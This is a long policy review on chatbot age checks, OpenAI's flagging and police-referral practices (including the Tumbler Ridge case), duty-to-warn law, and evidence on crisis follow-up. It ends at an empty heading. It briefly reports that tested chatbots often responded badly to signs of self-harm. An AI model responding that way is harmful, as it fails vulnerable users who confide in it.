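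Much of the wider research on mental health chatbots applies poorly to people in trouble. *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens* (Kollig, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies published up to 2024. In 29 of them the participants were not patients, and most of the chatbots were prototypes that followed fixed rules and could not hold the open conversations people now have with ChatGPT.

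### When a service starts checking

Some people leave when a chatbot asks for proof of age. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that seemed to come from teenagers. One user described giving up a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked them to verify their face. They feared that hackers would get their information or that someone would identify them. The researchers reworded the posts to protect their writers.

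One post shows that this can happen but not how often. People who pass a face scan quickly have little reason to write about it on Reddit. The study also used a language model to guess which posts came from teenagers, so the user who left may have been an adult.

Another user in the same collection had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. An age check that revealed no name might have kept the user who feared a face scan, but it would not have helped the minor, whom the age limit itself excluded.

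Aylo, which owns Pornhub, has said that its traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80% after the state began requiring age checks in January 2023. This shows that checks can change behaviour on a large scale, though many visitors probably moved to sites that did not check. The figure is a poor guide to how chatbot users would respond. Someone who wants pornography can find a substitute in seconds and may be embarrassed to link an identity document to it, while many chatbot users already have an account and a long history they would not want to lose.

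### Measuring the effect on chatbots

A chatbot company could settle much of this question with an experiment. It could randomly assign consenting adults who were new to the service to enter with no login, an account under any email address, an age signal with no name attached, or a document check. Another group would do a task that was as tedious as the document check but revealed nothing about them, such as a long puzzle. If as many people quit at the puzzle as at the document check, the problem would be the effort rather than the loss of anonymity.

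The company would also need to vary what it promised. It would tell a random half of each group that the service never contacts anyone about a user, and the other half that it may contact someone the user has chosen if the user's life seems to be in danger. Both promises would have to be true, and every version would have to offer the same crisis lines. Everyone would be talking to a machine, so the results could separate the effect of being identified from the effect of knowing that the service might contact someone.

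Most importantly, the company should count everyone assigned to each group, including those who leave at the first screen, and measure what share go on to raise a sensitive subject. If a document check scared off every user who wanted to talk about abuse, those who remained might chat as freely as ever, and a comparison of completed conversations would show no harm.

A study needs more people when the subject is rarer. If 5% of people with unrestricted access would bring up something sensitive, about 6,700 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in that share, at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Detecting the same proportional fall from that rate would take about 235,000 people per group, which OpenAI could recruit but a university could not.

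Counting disclosures would still not show whether anyone was better off. Disclosing more does little good if the chatbot responds badly, as the chatbots Mock and colleagues tested often did to signs of self-harm. An independent survey firm could recruit the participants and, a month later, ask all of them, including those who had left, about their symptoms and whether they had found help elsewhere. The firm could give the chatbot company only a random code for each person, so that the survey itself did not identify people in the anonymous group. The most wary people would probably decline to take part, so the experiment would likely understate the effect on them.

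New York's law offers a cheaper but less precise test. If companies shared the data, researchers could compare how often people had sensitive conversations with chatbots there and in neighbouring states, before and after the law takes effect. However, some companies may remove flattery and other restricted features instead of checking ages, and others may do both. Use could then fall because New Yorkers disliked the changed chatbot rather than because they feared being identified.

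## Can companies recognise a user in danger, and should they alert the police?

Knowing users' identities helps a company protect them only if it can also tell which of them are in danger. Calling the police about the wrong person can do serious harm.

### How a flag becomes a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for violent plans in ChatGPT conversations. Software first scans the conversations using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. When it flags something, a trained reviewer reads the conversation and surrounding chats, and considers any pattern in the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to staff who investigate further and rate the danger against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people,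 OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. ChatGPT offers them crisis lines and urges them to contact someone they trust. After human review, the company may also notify a teenager's parent if their accounts are linked. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But the next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would contact the authorities if a suicidal minor was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents. The company needs to know who or where a user is only when it contacts parents or the authorities.

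OpenAI gave no accuracy figures when it described the process, so outsiders don't know what share of flags the reviewers dismiss or how many dangerous conversations the software misses. Even OpenAI would find it hard to count the missed conversations, because someone would have to read a large sample of unflagged ones. Mock and colleagues' tests don't provide either number, because they covered only chatbots' replies, and a separate classifier might catch signs of danger that a chatbot ignores, as the Raines allege happened with Adam.

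### Rare dangers and false alarms

Because few users are at risk, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal planning. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of those 1,500 people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would raise 1,350 true alarms and 9,985 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are at risk, would be only about 12%.

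| Illustration, per million users | People at risk | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk, 1% of others wrongly flagged | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Suicide risk, 0.1% of others wrongly flagged | 1,500 | 1,350 | About 1,000 | 57% |
| Planned attack, 0.1% of others wrongly flagged | 1 | 0.9 | About 1,000 | 0.09% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% makes the detector much more useful for suicide risk but helps far less with mass violence. If one user in a million is planning an attack, the improved detector still wrongly flags about 1,100 people for every attacker it finds.

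Human review can improve these odds. If reviewers keep 90% of the first detector's true alarms and dismiss 90% of its false ones, they are left with 1,215 people who are at risk and about 1,000 who aren't. The positive predictive value rises from 12% to 55%, but the software and the reviewers have now missed 285 of the original 1,500 people at risk. Real reviewers might do worse, because they read the same ambiguous text that the software misclassified.

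With 1.2 billion weekly users, the first detector would raise about 13.6 million alarms a week. If each took five minutes to check, OpenAI would need about 28,000 full-time reviewers, or almost 6,000 with the better detector. A company therefore has a strong financial reason to set a high threshold for alarms, which reduces false alarms but misses more people in danger. Each time a reviewer checks a false alarm, a stranger also reads a private conversation.

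Whether 12% is good enough depends on how the company responds to a flag. That rate means about seven false alarms for every true one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person at risk more than seven times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake. Showing a crisis line's number easily meets that standard, but sending a police officer to the user's home may not.

### How well clinicians predict suicide and violence

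People with clinical training also struggle to predict violence. In a 1993 *JAMA* study, Charles Lidz and colleagues followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients staff had expected to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not worried staff. For female patients, the predictions were no better than chance.

Structured assessments do somewhat better. In a 2012 *BMJ* study, Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples covering about 25,000 people. Of those rated moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit violence. Most of the samples were of offenders or psychiatric patients, among whom violence is fairly common. The same assessments would produce a much higher share of false alarms among ordinary chatbot users, because violence is rarer among them.

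Suicide is even harder to predict. Matthew Large and colleagues (2016) pooled 37 studies of psychiatric patients and found that about 5% of those classed as high-risk died by suicide over roughly five years. Almost half of the suicides were among patients classed as lower-risk. Bradley Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed statistical models and found that, for most of those predicting suicide deaths, 1% or fewer of the people flagged as at risk died by suicide.

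Saltz and Leibowicz quote a similar estimate from Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre. Litman said that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Saltz and Leibowicz add that a person can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation, so a correct judgement may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it.

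Detecting suicidal planning is very different from predicting a death. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the overall American rate, about three in every million would die in a given week, while a perfect detector of suicidal planning would flag 1,500 of the same million that week.

Detection is still useful, because people who are planning suicide need help whether or not they would have died. Some conversations require no prediction. If a user writes that she has just swallowed a bottle of pills, the company only has to decide whether to believe her. The hardest cases are those in which someone describes violence without a date, target or clear intention, and OpenAI faced one in June 2025.

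### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Tumbler Ridge is a small town in British Columbia, Canada. On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that about two dozen other people were injured.

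Eight months earlier, in June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated system flagged the messages, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that reviewers had considered a referral but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold required.

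Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it found this account only after her name became public. A verified name might have connected the two accounts sooner, although some kinds of pseudonym can also keep out banned users. Another drawback of the ban was that it ended the conversations that had worried the reviewers, while nobody outside the company knew about their concerns.

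Fortune (2026) reported that Altman apologised to the town in April, writing that "an apology is necessary to recognize the harm and irreversible loss". That month the families of seven people killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman in California, and in September people who had been at the shooting filed 30 more complaints. Bond reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the police and of aiding and abetting the attack. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the June messages a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and called the claim about that team's leader "absolutely false".

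British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that claim or the others. The week before, OpenAI had asked for dozens of the claims to be heard in British Columbia courts instead, because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation. Those subjects suggest that OpenAI might dispute the province's claim by arguing that other institutions had chances to prevent the attack.

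OpenAI went further in December, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that the company said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers support OpenAI's claim that the chatbot did not simply encourage her. They may also help the plaintiffs, because so many refusals suggest that the system had a great deal of evidence that something was wrong.

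The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge has ordered communications between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT made public. The June 2025 messages will matter more than either side's description of them, but outsiders would also need to know how many other users wrote similar things that month and never hurt anyone. OpenAI's decision looks very hard to defend if there were five, but if there were 50,000, a rule that caught Van Rootselaar would also have sent police after a huge number of harmless people.

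### OpenAI's looser rule

OpenAI has since made it easier for reviewers to refer a user to the police. Under the new criteria, reviewers can decide that a user poses an imminent risk even if the user has not discussed the target, method and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today.

O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not say exactly when they took effect, despite repeated questions from Global News. The date matters because, if the change came before February, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary's letter does not mention a review of those accounts.

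Between July and September 2026, OpenAI contacted law enforcement about users more than 200 times, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). That is about one referral for every six million weekly users. OpenAI is clearly selective, but the low rate doesn't show that it refers the right people.

OpenAI said its referrals to law enforcement were helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of these details.

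In one case that OpenAI cited as support, it passed information about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

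The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for something he would never have done. The missing replies might help to show whether he was writing fiction, making plans or following the chatbot's lead. A company that refers a user to the police should send enough of the conversation for officers to judge this, even though it exposes more of the user's private life.

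Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the law should require companies to report violent threats rather than let them decide. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to stay silent to protect its image. But it would also encourage companies to report weak cases, since they would risk a penalty for missing an attacker but probably none for wasting police time.

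### The duty to warn

The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

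California's Supreme Court ruled that her parents could sue the therapists. If a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. In this case a call to the police was not enough, which is a reason for caution about British Columbia's argument that one call could have saved eight people.

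American law does not usually require anyone to stop a stranger from hurting someone else. The court made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with a patient. A chatbot company's relationship with its users is similar in some ways. The company invites people to confide in its product, often for months, and it may be the only one that knows what they have said. Unlike a therapist, it can also search the full text of those conversations.

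The comparison is poor in other ways. A therapist chooses to treat a particular patient, is trained to judge danger, and can question the patient or arrange hospital admission. OpenAI has not examined any of its users, and no profession has set standards for predicting violence from chat logs. If receiving a threat were enough to create a special relationship, email providers might owe the same duty.

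The plaintiffs' best argument rests on the human review. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* had concluded that Poddar was dangerous, so the court did not have to decide whether he should have known. If OpenAI's investigators reached the same conclusion about Van Rootselaar, as the plaintiffs allege, the case is much closer to *Tarasoff* than it would be if no one had reviewed the flag. American courts also sometimes hold that anyone who takes on a protective task must do it with reasonable care. But if companies can be held liable only when they review flagged conversations, they may decide that it is safer not to review them.

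The victim must also be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. The county released him and he killed a boy within a day, but California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone in particular. A 1985 California statute likewise limits therapists' liability to serious threats against "reasonably identifiable" victims. This requirement suits a user's threats against an ex-wife better than fantasies about shooting people in an unspecified place.

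Other courts define victims more broadly. In 2016 Washington's Supreme Court allowed a claim against a psychiatrist whose patient had not threatened the people he killed. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist disclose a man's plan to murder prostitutes in one part of Vancouver, reasoning that they were an identifiable group. The pupils of a particular school could also be such a group. The Canadian court did not decide, however, whether the psychiatrist had to disclose the plan.

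OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Yet its policy now goes further than what California requires of therapists, since reviewers can refer a user to the police even if the user has named no target. The company seems to accept that it should sometimes warn the police while denying that anyone can sue when it doesn't.

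None of this law settles what duty a company has to a suicidal user. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist who had not warned a young woman's parents that she might kill herself. The Raines and other families rely on different claims, such as defective design.

### What happened to homicide rates

Justice William Clark dissented in *Tarasoff*, warning that the duty would make patients less willing to confide in therapists and lead to more violence. The economist Griffin Edwards tested that prediction in a 2014 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics*. Because states had adopted different rules at different times, Edwards could compare the change in homicide rates in states that made warnings mandatory with the change elsewhere, controlling for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year.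 Mandatory duties were associated with a 5% increase in homicides.

Edwards suggested that some patients avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts when they know a therapist must report them. Therapists might also turn away patients who seem dangerous. In either case, someone whom treatment could have calmed might not get it.

There are good reasons to doubt the result. Many states adopted their rules in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up murders in some places far more than in others, and adjusting for yearly national averages cannot remove that difference. The laws are also difficult to classify, because some states had unclear court rulings before they had a statute. Economists have since shown that such comparisons can mislead when places adopt a law at different times and its effects change over time. Edwards's homicide figures also cannot show whether patients had become less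 candid.

The effect also seems too large. People who are in therapy, or would be without the duty, probably commit less than a tenth of all homicides. Even if they committed a tenth, their homicides would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%.

The study is therefore weak evidence that the duty leads to more deaths. But it found no sign of a benefit, which is a problem for the assumption that reporting threats saves lives. The duty could plausibly do harm by making people less willing to talk, since students in the Californian trial were more willing to do so when a doctor promised confidentiality.

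A chatbot company might lose less than a therapist does when a dangerous user stops confiding in it, because it isn't treating anyone. But like the therapist, it would lose the warning, since users who expect to be reported can move to another service or run a model on their own computer. The users most likely to keep typing threats are those who don't know about the reporting policy or don't mean what they write.

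### Sending help to someone who has not asked for it

For decades, crisis lines have had to decide whether to use active rescue, which means sending emergency services without the caller's consent. Counsellors on America's 988 line may do this if they believe a suicide attempt is imminent or under way. The service has said that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services at all.

Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to 988's predecessor in which counsellors judged the caller to be at imminent risk. In about three-quarters of the calls, the counsellor got the caller to cooperate in staying safe, for example by agreeing to put away a weapon. In about a quarter, the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation. A chatbot might be less persuasive than a trained counsellor, but it could at least ask the user for their address before anyone tried to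 find it by other means.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the rescued callers would otherwise have died. Some surely would have, because an ambulance can save someone who has overdosed. Other callers may have been too frightened to ever call again. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear a psychiatric hospital will hold them against their will.

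In 2017 Facebook began using software to find posts by people who might be suicidal, and employees then decided whether to contact local emergency services. A chatbot company that alerted the police would be doing something similar. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that Facebook had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. The company did not publish how many of them were really in danger or what happened after responders arrived, so outsiders learned very little from the largest experiment of this kind.

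Police sometimes kill the person they were called to help. *The Washington Post* counted 178 such shootings by American officers between 2019 and 2021. Nobody keeps a national count of welfare checks, so the risk per visit cannot be calculated reliably, though it is probably small. The danger falls heavily on people in a mental health crisis, and an officer who knows only that a company's software flagged a conversation and a remote reviewer was worried may arrive expecting a threat.

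Harm can also come later, if the person is held in hospital. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary psychiatric holds in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there approve holds much more readily than others, and patients see one doctor or another largely by chance. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of a hold on borderline patients, whom one doctor would hold and another would send home. For those patients, a hold nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months and the risk of being charged with a violent crime.

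This is the most worrying evidence against routine police referral for suicidal users. A chatbot company's referrals would mostly add borderline cases, since people in obvious danger are more likely to have alarmed someone already. But the result comes from one county and does not apply to people whom every doctor would hold. It is also not evidence against sending an ambulance to a user who has taken an overdose.

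The responders do not have to be police. Denver sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some emergency calls. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne (2022) found that reports of the minor crimes the programme targeted fell by about a third in the areas it served, with no increase in violent crime, but they did not measure suicides. Many places have no such team, and a company in San Francisco may not know who will respond if it reports an emergency in a Brazilian town.

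The evidence supports asking a suicidal user for consent before sending help, preferably an ambulance or a crisis team, and sending it without consent only when an attempt seems imminent or under way. The case for telling the police is stronger when a user threatens other people, because the possible victims have not agreed to the risk and cannot protect themselves from a threat they don't know about. Even then, the company should contact the police only after a trained person has read the whole conversation and found a reason to believe the user might act.

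### Data that would settle the matter

OpenAI could measure how well its detectors work by having independent clinicians grade a sample of conversations without knowing which ones the software had flagged. A simple random sample would be wasteful, since 100,000 users would include only about 150 who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. Sampling heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold for flagging, and more lightly from the rest, would be better. The clinicians' grades would show how many people the software misses and how many it wrongly flags. Two clinicians should grade some of the conversations separately, because a detector's results can't be expected to match clinicians' grades more often than those grades match each other.

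For police referrals, the company should publish how many accounts its investigators considered, how many they referred and why, broken down by country and type of threat. It should then ask each police force whether officers found a weapon or a plan, detained or charged anyone, or concluded that there was no danger, and whether anyone got hurt. With a few hundred referrals a quarter, a small team could follow up every one. The company should also check whether users it decided not to refer later appeared in reports of violence, although it could do this only for those it can identify.

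Outcomes alone would not show whether referral helps, because investigators refer the people who worry them most. The method used in Allegheny County could avoid this problem. If OpenAI assigned borderline cases to reviewers at random, and some reviewers were stricter than others, researchers could compare what happened to similar users who were and weren't referred. There are probably too few planned attacks to study referrals for violence this way. The method could work for alerts to parents about suicidal teenagers, which are likely to be far more common, if families agreed to answer questions a few months later.

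Researchers would also need to know whether the policy discourages people from disclosing violent or suicidal thoughts. Many Canadians learned from the news about Tumbler Ridge that OpenAI might report them to the police, while the news probably reached fewer people in other countries. OpenAI could compare how often Canadians and others mentioned such thoughts before and after February 2026, using totals that identify nobody. A lasting fall in Canada alone would suggest that some people had stopped using the chatbot or kept quiet for fear of the police, though distress over the shooting itself could increase the number of mentions.

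## Does follow-up after a crisis help, and what must a service know to offer it?

A suicidal user who doesn't need an ambulance tonight may still be in danger next week. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) cites earlier studies in which 43.2% of callers to the American crisis line had suicidal thoughts again within weeks. A call or message during those weeks might help, but the service needs a way to reach the person. The case for collecting users' contact details therefore depends heavily on whether follow-up works.

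### Letters to people who refused treatment

Jerome Motto, a Californian psychiatrist, began testing follow-up in the 1970s. Many patients who had been suicidal refused further treatment after leaving hospital. Motto sent some of them short letters with messages such as "We hope things are going well for you" and asked for nothing in return, according to The Mental Elf's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*.

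In a trial published in 2001, Motto and Alan Bostrom randomly assigned 843 people who had refused treatment to receive either letters for five years or no letters. Their *Post-Crisis Suicide Prevention Without Therapy* reports that the suicide rate was lower in the letter group in each of the five years, and that the two rates converged after the letters stopped. The difference was statistically significant in the first two years, according to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Crisis Center Guidance* (2022). Suicide is rare even among people at high risk, so a few deaths could have changed the result.

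The trial is more relevant to chatbots than its age suggests, because everyone in it had turned down professional care. But the participants had already met the hospital's staff, and the hospital had their names and addresses.

### Phone calls after a hospital visit

In a World Health Organization trial, Alexandra Fleischmann and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 1,867 people who had attempted suicide to usual care, with or without follow-up. The patients came from emergency departments in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2018) describes the follow-up as a one-hour session about suicidal behaviour and sources of help, then nine phone calls or visits over 18 months, five of them in the first 11 weeks.

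Over those 18 months, 2.2% of the usual-care group died by suicide, compared with 0.2% of the follow-up group. But the rates of repeat suicide attempts were nearly the same, at 7.5% with usual care and 7.6% with follow-up. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* notes that the rate of repeat attempts varied substantially between the five sites.

A tenfold difference in deaths with no difference in attempts is odd. Follow-up may have led people to choose less lethal methods or call for help sooner. Staff also spoke to the follow-up group more often, so they may have heard about attempts they would have missed in the other group. The result may also be partly due to chance, since it is based on about 20 deaths.

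A large American study, ED-SAFE, compared patients who arrived at different times instead of randomising them. Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, followed 1,376 adults who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts. Eight emergency departments first gave patients their usual care, then began screening everyone for suicide risk. In the last phase they added a further risk check, a safety plan and up to seven phone calls over the following year. Within a year, 23% of patients attempted suicide with usual care, 22% with screening alone and 18% in the last phase. If the additions caused the whole difference between the first and last phases, hospitals had to offer them to about 22 people to keep one from making an attempt.

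The evidence for that difference is borderline. It was not statistically significant in the simplest comparison over time (p = 0.08), but it was after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients (p = 0.03). Something else that changed between 2010 and 2013 could also explain it. Only 61% of the patients took at least one call, though the callers left messages and sent letters to those who didn't pick up. Among patients who completed the first call, only 37% said they had received a written safety plan, so the calls and letters may account for much of any benefit.

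People who receive follow-up from a crisis line tend to value it. In *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2018) gathered data on 550 suicidal callers who had received follow-up from 41 counsellors at six centres. Of those interviewed, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves and 90.6% said it had kept them safe. However, the study had no comparison group, and callers who disliked the idea of follow-up could refuse it. Someone who has survived a crisis also cannot know what would have happened without the call.

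### Less encouraging results

Several studies of follow-up found little or no benefit. Messiah, Notredame and colleagues (2019), in *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm*, re-examined an inconclusive trial in 23 French hospitals that had combined crisis cards, calls and postcards. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services* describes a trial of postcards with 772 patients, which found no significant difference, and a trial of phone calls with 605 patients. In the phone trial, 12% of people who received a call after one month attempted suicide again, compared with 22% of the control group, but the groups did not differ significantly overall. People who answer the phone may be doing better than those who don't, which would make the calls look more effective than they were.

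The largest studies concern callers to the Veterans Crisis Line in the United States, who probably resemble chatbot users more than hospital patients do. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* covered 102,709 veterans and found no association between the letters and suicide attempts, but veterans who received letters used more mental health care. A later study of 186,514 callers also found more outpatient care but no association with deaths or suicidal behaviour, according to MDedge's *What Effect Can a ‘Caring Message’ Intervention Have?* The first study randomised who signed the letters, not who received them, so neither result is as strong as its sample size suggests.

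*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), the latest meta-analysis, is more favourable. It reviewed 36 randomised trials with 9,552 participants. In the 23 trials that measured repeat attempts, brief therapy or follow-up contact reduced the odds of another attempt by 28% (95% confidence interval 5% to 46%). If 20 in 100 people would otherwise make another attempt, about 15 would do so with this help.

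Trials with disappointing results may never be published. When Homan and colleagues used a standard method to correct for missing trials, the reduction in odds shrank to 16% and was no longer statistically significant. They considered the correction unstable because the trials differed so much, and they did not think publication bias explained their result.

The pooled figure also combines therapy sessions with simple letters and calls. The Mental Elf concludes that the evidence is strongest for brief therapy, which is true for suicidal thoughts, but the nine brief therapy trials that measured attempts did not, on their own, show a statistically significant reduction. Homan and colleagues give no separate pooled figure for letters and calls. Follow-up after a hospital visit therefore probably prevents some attempts, but the evidence that a friendly message is enough is much weaker.

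### From hospital patients to chatbot users

People who go to an emergency department for self-harm or with suicidal thoughts are at unusually high risk of suicide. Goldman-Mellor, Olfson and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Suicide and Other Mortality With Emergency Department Presentation*, studied such patients in California. In the year after the visit, the suicide rate was 56.8 times that of comparable people in the general population for patients who came for self-harm, and 31.4 times for those who came with suicidal thoughts.

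Even if follow-up cuts the odds of a suicide attempt by the same proportion in every group, it prevents fewer attempts in groups at lower risk. If it cuts the odds by 28%, a service must follow up about 21 people to prevent one attempt in a group where 20% would otherwise attempt suicide, and about 180 in a group where 2% would. Chatbot users who describe a suicide plan are surely at higher risk than the average user, but a company that doesn't know who they are will struggle to find out how many later make an attempt.

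The trials also provide little evidence about digital contact. Only one of the 36 that Homan and colleagues reviewed used digital technology. *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes a trial in which suicidal military personnel who received caring text messages had fewer suicide attempts over 12 months, but the texts did not improve the main outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and emergencies such as hospital admission. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* describes a planned trial of texts with 510 stressed or distressed veterans and service members, conducted entirely online. Its participants should resemble chatbot users more than hospital patients do.

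Another difference is who gets in touch. The Mental Elf suggests that follow-up may work partly because people know someone has not forgotten them. If so, a hospital patient may be glad to hear from a nurse, but an automated message from a software company might do very little.

Some similarities between chatbot users and patients in the follow-up studies suggest that follow-up might still help. Motto's patients had refused treatment, and many young people in RAND's survey had told nobody about their chats. People without other support may benefit most from a call, but they may also be hard to reach. ED-SAFE excluded anyone without a permanent home or reliable phone.

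### A phone number and permission

Crisis lines already offer follow-up to people whose identity they have not checked. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's 2022 guidance set out preliminary follow-up rules for the service that became 988. Counsellors would ask permission to call back anyone who had been suicidal within the past day. They would normally make the first call within 24 to 72 hours, try at least three times if nobody answered, and speak to the person at least twice.

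The sample consent form has spaces for a name and phone number, but counsellors don't need to see ID, and a nickname would do for a phone call. The form focuses more on privacy at home, with the counsellor asking when to call, whether to leave a voicemail, and what to say if someone else picks up. If a woman's husband checks her phone, a company that gets these details wrong could harm her more than one that knows her legal name.

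Chatbot companies could choose among several forms of follow-up, each with different requirements.

| Form of follow-up | What the company must hold | Who else might learn of the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Message in the app at the next visit | An account or cookie that identifies a returning user | Anyone who shares the device or account |
| Text to the user | A phone number | Anyone who sees the phone |
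| Handover to a crisis line | Nothing, if the user gives their number directly to the line | The counsellor |
| Parental alert | A link between the parent's and child's accounts | The parent |
| Alert to a chosen contact | The contact's email address or phone number | The contact |

A message in the app requires the least new information, but it can't reach a user who doesn't return, and it is largely untested. In a pilot described in *Evaluating the acceptability, feasibility, and appropriateness of treatment engagement strategies*, a clinical team sent caring messages to 59 patients through its health-record system. The pilot was designed to test whether the messages were practical and acceptable, not whether they prevented suicide attempts, and only 14 patients completed the survey about them.

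A text message can reach someone who has stopped using the chatbot. The company could let the user choose the wording, so that a message on a locked screen reveals nothing. It could also delete the number after the last text. The chatbot company doesn't need to know the user's legal name, though the phone company may know it in countries that require SIM card registration.

Handing the user over to a crisis line looks like the best option for most adults who agree to it. The chatbot can open a call or chat with the line, and a trained counsellor can then ask for a phone number and permission to call back, so the chatbot company never needs the number. But the user has to talk to a person, which some chose a chatbot to avoid, and a counsellor may send emergency services in the most serious cases. Crisis lines would also need enough staff, since even a small share of ChatGPT's users could produce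 a huge number of calls.

Parental alerts suit a child whose parents are likely to help. OpenAI introduced them in September 2025 as part of its parental controls. Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other must accept it. If software and human reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI can alert the parent without sharing the conversation. The teenager can later unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

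The alert does nothing for a teenager who never linked an account or who uses ChatGPT without logging in. There is also little direct evidence on whether such alerts help. McCabe and colleagues describe a pilot trial with 49 American teenagers at risk of suicide, in which a social worker met the teenager and a parent, then sent a note and telephoned. The intervention seemed to reduce depression, but it was built around a planned meeting, so the result may not apply to an unexpected alert on a parent's phone.

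### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

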